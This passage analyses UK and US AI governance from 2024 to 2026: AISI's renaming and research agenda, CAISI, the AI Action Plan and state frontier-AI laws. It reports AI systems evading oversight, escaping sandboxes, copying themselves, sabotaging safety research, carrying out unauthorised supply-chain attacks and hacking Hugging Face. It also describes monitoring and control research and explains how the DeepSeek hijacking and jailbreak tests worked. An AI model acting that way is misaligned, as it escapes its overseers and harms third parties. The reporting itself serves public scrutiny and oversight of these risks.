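The institute carried out two studies of bias, which it showed at Bletchley and described the following February (AI Safety Institute, 2024). One repeated an earlier experiment on stereotypes in AI-generated images, with newer models and more of them. The images had improved, but the stereotypes remained. The other study used a new test. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, and had a language model act as a friend who recommends a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested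 becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13 per cent of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian. This was a good test because the bias it measured could cost a real user money.

This work seems to have had no sequel. In the same paper, the institute announced that it would build on the work by concentrating on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning AI's effects on people's feelings and beliefs. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* of May 2024 described tests covering cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which set out its priorities that October, gave the manipulation of beliefs and the safety of AI advice as examples of effects on society.

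Kyle was roughly right about the institute's work but wrong about its remit. AISI had stopped working on bias about a year before he ruled it out, and the promise he withdrew had produced only two small demonstrations. Withdrawing it was still a small loss, because a young institute can return to a task in its remit as it grows, and AISI was planning to grow a great deal. After February 2025, its director would have had to overrule a minister to resume work on bias.

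Giving up "freedom of speech" is stranger, since the founding document had not listed it among the priorities for testing. The phrase may have been meant for Washington, where Republicans associated "safety" with censorship, though Kyle did not say so.

Kyle told Onwurah that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports technical and social remedies, and through work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what their sellers claim. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models before release. Existing regulators also enforce the law where firms use AI. In February 2026, Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI, that none was dedicated to it, and that lack of money was their main difficulty.

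### What the institute studied afterwards

The trade press saw the announcement as a bigger break than Kyle said it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* predicted an institute devoted to countering cyber threats. But in March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out technical research on both misuse and the possibility that developers lose control of highly intelligent systems.

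A much longer document followed in May. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse, for which the institute had built more than 80 automated tests;
- "dual-use science", mainly chemistry and biology, whose details it withheld;
- criminal misuse, the subject of the new team that works with the Home Office;
- autonomous systems;
- societal resilience, described as new for 2025;
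- human influence, which covers persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots.

Bias is not an area of its own, and the agenda has no project on it.

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. In its early work, the team wrote a large set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. It put these to various models and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. The team acknowledged that this measured only whether a model complied with a single written request, and it planned studies with human participants to test whether the answers would make anyone more capable of committing crimes.

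Loss of control takes up far more of the agenda than crime does. The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks that an AI system would need to master to copy itself across the internet, including one in which it had to secretly extract a model's weights while doing legitimate work under automated monitoring. A separate control team assumed that a model might try to cause harm and looked for monitoring and restrictions that would stop it. An alignment team worked on the harder problem of building systems that wouldn't try to cause harm, starting with honesty. This work does not fit the claim that the institute had narrowed its attention to hackers and terrorists, and it is strong evidence that "security", in British usage, includes loss of control.

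The institute's blog allows a rough comparison over time. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming and 72 from then until 26 October 2026, an increase from about two a month to between three and four. Only one of the earlier posts, on structured arguments that a system is safe, is clearly devoted to loss of control. At least fifteen of the later posts are about models that evade oversight or act against instructions, or about how to prevent this. None of the 97 titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination.

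Counts like these can be misleading. The February 2024 post that contains the two bias studies doesn't mention them in its summary, so a later post could also contain a bias study that its summary leaves out. The institute also tested models for biological risks the whole time but published less about them. Only two of the 72 later posts are mainly about biology, both from the last week of October 2026.

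The AI Security Institute published results from some of that testing in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of work on more than 30 systems. For biology, the institute had tested AI-written protocols in a real laboratory, and had compared non-experts who used a model to plan how to recover a virus with others who had only the internet. It had also tested simplified versions of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its test runs for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and found no case in which a model had reasoned openly about doing so.

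The Trends Report also has a full chapter on effects on society. It describes a survey of nearly 2,500 voters and two randomised trials on whether people who use chatbots to research politics end up misinformed. It also covers large experiments on persuasion and a representative survey of 2,028 people on whether they turn to AI for emotional support. The institute said it studied effects closely tied to what models can do and left aside more diffuse economic or environmental ones, but in February 2026 it published a pilot study of workplace productivity, carried out with the government's Future of Work Unit.

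AISI's evaluations in 2026 follow the same pattern, with more work in every area except bias. AISI tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and worked with its American counterpart to examine the Chinese model Kimi K3. It measured whether agents could break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers run them, and whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also built tests of whether models help with fraud and whether chatbots deny being machines. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install.

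In 2026 the institute itself lost control of its agents during a routine cyber test, and they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, described its security changes on 1 October, and later that month examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

The evidence on resources is the weakest. Neither Kyle's three texts nor the research agenda gives a budget. The AI Safety Institute reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. That is a boast in a press release, but together with the institute's growing output it makes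 a hidden cut unlikely. The institute also awarded outside researchers 20 grants in April 2025 for work on AI's wider effects on society, under a scheme it had opened before the renaming. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which also has other funders, announced 60 grants totalling £27 million.

### AI Now's criticism and the question of access

Some of the sharpest criticism of the new name concerned security rather than bias. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies, was worried about AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. AI companies had recently announced plans to bring their models into national security work. Khlaaf argued that such models have security flaws and that enemies can extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that AISI might look into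 this, but feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to these systems being approved before they were ready. She said proper evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

The announcement quoted Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, alongside Kyle, but Hogarth did not directly answer Khlaaf's question about how independent the institute's scrutiny would be. He instead described what it scrutinised, saying that its "focus from the start has been on security" and that its scientists evaluated "serious risks to the public". His claim about the institute's focus is half true, since its tests had mostly dealt with dangers that a security official would recognise, but its founding document had put both safety and security in scope. In the same announcement, the government disclosed an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

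AISI's record since then is mixed. Its founding document rules out declaring any system safe, and the institute has reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested and published unflattering results about named products. But none of its listed posts is about military use of frontier models, which was Khlaaf's main concern. Some such work may be secret. AISI also depends on companies for access to the models it tests, which makes her point about industry matter in a way she hadn't mentioned.

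In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to see two new Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but AISI had written that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

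AISI had no legal right to demand access to a model before or after it was renamed in February 2025, so the change of name did not weaken its powers. They had always been weak, though this became obvious in 2026.

Parliament has also had trouble with access, in its case to the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request and was then given a date when MPs were away.

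### The law that did not arrive

A statute could have given AISI or a regulator the power to enforce its demands. Labour came to office in 2024 with a manifesto commitment on the safe development and use of frontier models, and many people expected an AI bill. In evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness said the government was rumoured to have delayed even the consultation on the bill. The witness also expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

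By spring 2026 ministers were describing a policy that didn't seem to need such a bill. When asked about compulsory safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, with the medical regulator handling AI in medicine, the financial regulator handling AI in banks, and so on. In May, in an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, he listed the government's three means of making AI development responsible: AISI, a bigger assurance industry, and regulation at the point of use.

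The approach makes sense for a faulty medical tool or a biased hiring program, but it works badly for loss of control, because a model can do damage before it has any users. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (4 September 2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering statutory requirements.

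The government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. The next day a Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, was due to present a bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, but the wording of this one is notable because it presents loss of control as a matter of national security. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage "the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to displace or subvert human authorities.

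On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill, citing the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress on a government bill under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The committee wanted a broader bill than the one Labour has yet to introduce. If the witness was right about how narrow Labour's bill would be, passing it would have done little about discrimination.

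The government next looked at an existing cyber security bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported on 12 October that ministers would amend it to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, and that the plans included reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, pointed out that the government was only considering these measures, with no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. The reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not on the companies whose models caused it. As of October 2026 her description is accurate, and no British law imposes a duty on developers that is specific to frontier models.

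### The position for each risk

The table compares Britain in October 2026 with Britain just before the renaming. "Mandate" and "practice" refer mainly to AISI, and "instrument" to any legal duty or power.

| Risk | Wording | Mandate | Instrument | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | More prominent; now the main reason given for the institute | Kept, with ordinary crime added | Unchanged: access by agreement | More testing, and a new team on crime |
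| Loss of control | Missing from the press release; back ten days later; part of ministers' plans for the cyber bill in 2026 | Kept | Unchanged: access by agreement; reporting of incidents under consideration | Much more published work, and grants for alignment research |
| Product failures | Little change | Mostly with other regulators; AISI's agenda adds harm from unreliable outputs | Unchanged: regulators' existing powers | Little published by AISI before or after |
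| Discrimination and other harm to rights | Bias ruled out by name | Bias removed from AISI; left to regulators and smaller government schemes | Unchanged: existing law | Two studies in 2023, no sign of any since |
| Manipulation and false information | "Freedom of speech" ruled out; manipulation not mentioned | Kept, under the name "human influence" | No power specific to frontier models | More and larger studies, on persuasion, voters and emotional dependence |

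## The United States federal government in 2025

Britain renamed its institute but kept most of the work. In the United States, President Donald Trump ended the main federal duty on AI developers on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration removed "safety" from US AISI's name more than four months later.

Executive Order 14148, which Trump signed that day, is hardly about AI. The order, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda. Its preamble deals with diversity programmes, borders and climate policy, and it lists Biden's AI order, number 14110, between an order on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank. CIO Dive later wrote that Trump had objected to the AI order's reporting duty on the grounds that it burdened companies too much and held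 back innovation.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The only fault in AI systems that Trump wanted to prevent was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

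The order told three of Trump's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and grant every available exemption until they had done so. Guidance that agencies had already finished therefore remained in effect after Biden's order was revoked, at least until it was reviewed. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

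### The end of the reporting duty

The most important loss was companies' duty to report large training runs and the results of red-team tests to the government. It had barely taken effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of it, sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning powerful models. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to confirm in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed. The bureau took comments until 11 October and had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

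Companies had answered only one survey, so the government lost little information it was already receiving. But it gave up regular information about training plans, security measures and dangerous test results over the following years, when models became much more capable.

The bureau had justified the rule almost entirely on national defence grounds. It argued that officials needed to know which models existed, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them, because arms makers were building AI into aircraft, sensors and cyber tools. The tests on biology, software vulnerabilities and self-replication were meant to help it prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. An administration that only preferred the word "security" to "safety" would have had good reason to keep this duty, so Trump's decision to drop it suggests that Washington changed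 more than its vocabulary.

Trump could still bring it back. The bureau's power to demand such information rests on the Defense Production Act and an older executive order, and he revoked neither. The planned rule on cloud providers' foreign customers also kept its legal basis. Biden had based that plan on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect. However, officials no longer had an instruction to use either power on AI.

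Instructions for other unfinished projects also no longer applied. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) had required officials to take steps towards making parts of NIST's AI risk guidance compulsory for critical infrastructure. It had also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models produce outputs that could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

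### Staff cuts and new terms for NIST's partners

Neither of Trump's January orders mentioned US AISI, which carried on inside NIST, but its staff's jobs were less secure. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported on 19 February that all NIST's probationary employees, most of them recent hires, were expecting dismissal, which would leave the young institute "gutted". Lawfare reported that the administration planned to dismiss 497 employees. Fortune (2025) noted that this was odd because Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

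By March, Wired was reporting that "dozens" of people at NIST had lost their jobs, far fewer than 497. None of these reports gives a figure for the institute itself, so the claim that it was gutted is based on a forecast. The institute did lose its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who announced in February that she would step down. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* reported that none of the institute's staff were due to attend the Paris summit with Vice President Vance.

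The institute worked with more than 200 outside organisations, and in March NIST sent its research partners a new agreement. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, said that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. NIST now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which repeats phrases from Trump's January order. It had also dropped from the agreement the development of tools to authenticate content, trace its origin and label synthetic media. One working group was to design tests that would "expand America's global AI position". In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) also reported that the directive on ideological bias had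 begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

Taking "AI safety" off a list of skills does not by itself stop any project, and for three months the institute still had "safety" in its name while working under terms that omitted the word. Removing the labelling and tracing of AI-made content mattered more because this was practical work. Kelly had described it in 2024 as a focus of the institute, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, and it was most of what the federal government had been doing about false information.

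Wired reported that it was unclear whether the new terms would affect most researchers. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, said the changes came more or less directly from the White House and that she was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". If she is right, the new wording may have protected the institute's existing work. An anonymous researcher expected that algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics would now go unchecked.

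That fear depends on what "ideological bias" means. A chatbot that favours one political party has an ideological bias, but a tenant-screening program that wrongly rejects poorer applicants discriminates even if it has no political slant. A test for slant would not detect that discrimination. Slant is still legitimate to measure, and Wired cited a 2021 study in which Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, objected to treating AI bias as ideological at all.

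### The six tasks of CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name it kept until 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses "safety" only in the institute's old name. The statement lists six tasks for the office, which the table compares with US AISI's work under Biden.

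| CAISI's task | US AISI's earlier work | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help with voluntary industry standards | Guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, including red-team tests | Kept, but only for security |
| Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for national security risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; tests for the same risks; study of whether models could become deceptive | Kept, without any mention of deception |
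| Assessments of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and international competition | No comparable task | New |
| Search for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Security tests without a special task for foreign models | New emphasis |
| Joint evaluation work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Work with the energy and homeland security departments and other agencies | Kept and widened |
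| Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; American dominance of standards | Cooperation with allied governments and their institutes | New purpose |

None of the six tasks covers bias or the labelling of AI-made content. Lutnick's statement also has no equivalent to the discriminatory outputs included in Biden's definition of red-teaming.

It is less clear whether CAISI's work still covered loss of control. The words "such as" leave the list of national security risks open, and a model that escapes its operators could threaten national security. But the department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which an official could cite to put off work on dangers that had so far appeared mainly in experiments. The only covert behaviour it mentioned was in adversaries' systems. Searching a foreign model for a hidden backdoor requires many of the same methods as testing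 whether an American model deceives its overseers, so CAISI could keep the skills even though its published tasks mentioned only the first kind of test.

Lutnick said of the change that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The promise of freedom also meant little, since US AISI had no more power to limit anyone than CAISI would have.

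The task of opposing foreign rules was a bigger departure. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press said that CAISI seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, but conceded that US AISI had also served American dominance. The evidence since then is mixed. The United States stayed in the international network of institutes, whose later guidance builds on a NIST document, but this is consistent with both American influence and ordinary technical cooperation. CAISI now had to both test American models and defend their makers against foreign regulators, so a foreign government could reasonably question how far to trust its results.

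### What the AI Action Plan kept

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the AI action plan that Trump had ordered in January. The plan's introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most of the plan's recommendations concern deregulation, data centres, energy, exports and AI adoption. It also recommends limiting funds for states with burdensome AI rules. In December, Trump issued an order that went further against state laws.

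The best-known recommendation concerns NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. In AGORA's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House recommends that NIST remove the framework's references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Bias, fairness and discrimination are not on this list, so NIST could follow the recommendation exactly and still advise employers to check whether a hiring program wrongly rejects women. It could not, however, keep the references to misinformation, because the list includes that risk by name.

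A less noticed recommendation could do more to reduce protection. The White House wanted a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had begun under Biden, to make sure that none advanced theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted to review the commission's final orders and settlements, and to change or set aside any that did so. Unlike NIST's framework, which is voluntary, a settlement is binding on the company that the commission accused.

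Other parts of the plan resemble a safety programme. One passage begins by admitting that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The White House recommended three remedies:

- a technology programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on interpretability (explaining how a model arrives at its outputs), on systems for controlling AI, and on resistance to attack;
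- priority for these subjects in the government's next research strategy;
- a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

The Institute for Law & AI judged that all three would probably help make frontier AI more secure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found six areas where the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk, starting with this one.

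Researchers use much the same techniques against loss of control, but the White House gave a different reason for funding them. Biden's order treated a model's escape from human control as a danger in itself. The passage on interpretability treats unpredictable models as a problem because the armed forces and others cannot rely on them where lives are at stake. A scientist who studies whether a model hides its intentions might do the same experiments for either reason. The motive makes more difference to what happens to the results. Biden's order required developers to report tests for self-replication, whereas a research programme does not require them to run or disclose any tests.

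The plan addresses misuse more directly. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed its attention to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and said both parties should support it. AGORA's summary lists national security assessments and biosecurity measures among the plan's priorities. The White House also wanted CAISI and the security agencies to help American developers guard their technology against hackers and disloyal staff.

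On product failures, the White House said evaluations could be a "critical tool" for measuring AI's reliability in regulated industries, and suggested that regulators explore using them "over time" to apply existing law. It recommended guidelines for agencies to run their own tests, preparations for AI failures that disrupt critical services, and testing grounds for AI in farming, transport and health care. But it also blamed slow adoption in health care partly on distrust and complex regulation, and wanted a "try-first" culture. According to the plan, the budget office had already reduced "onerous rules" on AI within government.

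Deepfakes were the only false content that the plan still treated as a risk. Trump had already signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, and the plan added proposals to help courts deal with faked evidence. These measures protect the people in the images and the parties to a lawsuit, but they do not address the false news stories or political propaganda that "misinformation" had also covered.

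### The order against "woke AI"

Three executive orders accompanied the plan (Bajraktari, *Winning the AI Race*). One of them, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. The plan itself recommends more broadly that the government contract only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

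The government can enforce the order by cancelling the contract of a supplier that breaks its terms. That makes the order stronger than the fairness guidance that Biden's officials wrote for many private uses of AI. The order does not apply to models that companies sell to private customers, but it could still affect them, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate version for the government.

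Nobody has a neutral measure of objectivity on contested political questions, so in practice the buyer, an administration with strong views, has to decide what counts as objective. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the rule could alienate Democrats who worry about misinformation and bias in AI outputs. The order also conflicts somewhat with the plan's demand that government policy not interfere with free expression in AI. Most important for coverage, the government now had a rule about bias in the answers that officials receive, while it was withdrawing support for work on bias in decisions about tenants, job applicants and patients.

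### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known publication of 2025, an evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek released on 30 September, shows how it understood its new tasks. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that CAISI classed Chinese models as "adversary AI". According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

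NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* put the result bluntly: DeepSeek lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. The largest performance gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives figures for the other tests:

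- *Hijacking.* An attacker plants instructions for an AI agent to follow in place of its user's. R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to obey, and in simulations the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.
- *Jailbreaking.* A user words a harmful request so as to get past the model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of such requests, the American models with 8 per cent.
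- *Political narratives.* DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.
- *Price.* One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

The hijacking and jailbreaking tests are safety work, and they are useful to people outside government. A firm that wants an agent to read its customers' emails should know how easily an email from a stranger could take over the agent. The jailbreaking result bears directly on misuse, and the figure of 8 per cent for American models shows that they can be jailbroken too. Price and popularity are trade matters, which an institute devoted to safety would have had little reason to measure. The test of political narratives covers manipulation, but only by a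 foreign government.

None of the main findings of CAISI's evaluation concerns biological or chemical weapons, loss of control or discrimination. Leaving these out may be reasonable for a single evaluation of models that lagged behind the American ones, and CAISI may have kept its most sensitive results private. American models came out ahead in all four categories that NIST announced. That may well be accurate, but it is also the result that CAISI's superiors wanted, and the comparison would be more persuasive if it had come from an office without a duty to promote the American side.

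Besides studying China, CAISI worked with Britain's AISI, according to NIST, and its Applied Systems team wrote about the science of measuring AI. Neither effort provides a public equivalent of the quarterly reports that Biden's proposed rule would have required from American developers.

### Federal coverage at the end of 2025

The table compares federal AI policy in December 2025 with that of a year earlier. "Instrument" includes guidance and purchasing rules as well as legal duties.

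| Risk | Wording | Mandate | Instrument | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Kept, as a matter of national security | Kept; named among CAISI's tasks | Weaker: compulsory reports ended, voluntary agreements remained | Testing continued; published jailbreaking results for DeepSeek and American models |
| Loss of control | No longer named in the orders or CAISI's tasks; "control" and "interpretability" in the Action Plan | Unclear for CAISI; research recommended for DARPA and others | Weaker: compulsory reports on self-replication tests ended | No prominent published tests; extent of unpublished work unknown |
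| Product failures | "Reliability" and faster adoption | Evaluation methods for agencies and regulated industries | Existing law remained; consumer protection cases and settlements under review | Mostly plans for testing grounds and guidelines |
| Discrimination and other harm to rights | "Ideological bias" in place of fairness | Dropped from NIST's terms for partners; absent from CAISI's tasks | Civil rights law remained; Biden's programme of guidance lost its basis; new purchasing rule on political neutrality | No published CAISI work on discrimination |
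| Manipulation and false information | "Misinformation" marked for removal; foreign influence and deepfakes kept | Labelling of AI-made content dropped; foreign influence added | New law on sexual deepfakes; advice on faked evidence proposed | Test of Chinese political narratives |

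## American state laws and the federal attempt to override them

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting funds for states with burdensome AI rules. On 29 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to assess and report catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three cover misuse for weapons and loss of control. President Trump had recently ended a requirement that companies report to the federal government on those two risks. Colorado, by contrast, postponed and then repealed its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, the first such state law.

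### The harm that the three laws cover

California passed SB 53 after Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a working group to propose an alternative. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", with a light-touch approach that relied on transparency.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two conditions for a "catastrophic risk". The first is scale. A frontier model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The second is that the model does one of three things:

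- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item is loss of control, a phrase California's legislators also used in the law's opening findings. The item on cyberattacks covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is arguably providing that oversight, so the attack could fall outside the definition however much damage it did. President Biden's order had covered models that enable powerful cyberattacks, whether or not a human directed the attacks.

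New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced much of the text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026.

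None of the three laws deals with biased decisions, false information or everyday product failures. For example, they do not cover a faulty medical tool that harms 40 patients one at a time.

### Duties and penalties

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was also the provisional threshold in Biden's order. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and, normally every three months, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so raises the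 risk of catastrophe.

Much of this turns the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 into law. One of those commitments was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its own thresholds. None of the three laws requires this directly, but a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so the commitment is binding on any company that has included it in its framework.

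Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. The table adds details from the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and from a late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
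| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Loss of control named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report an incident (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
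| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The annual audit in Illinois is the biggest addition. The auditor sees unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, and the law leaves the content of the framework mostly to the company, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, since people who know AI safety often lack formal audit experience, and vice versa.

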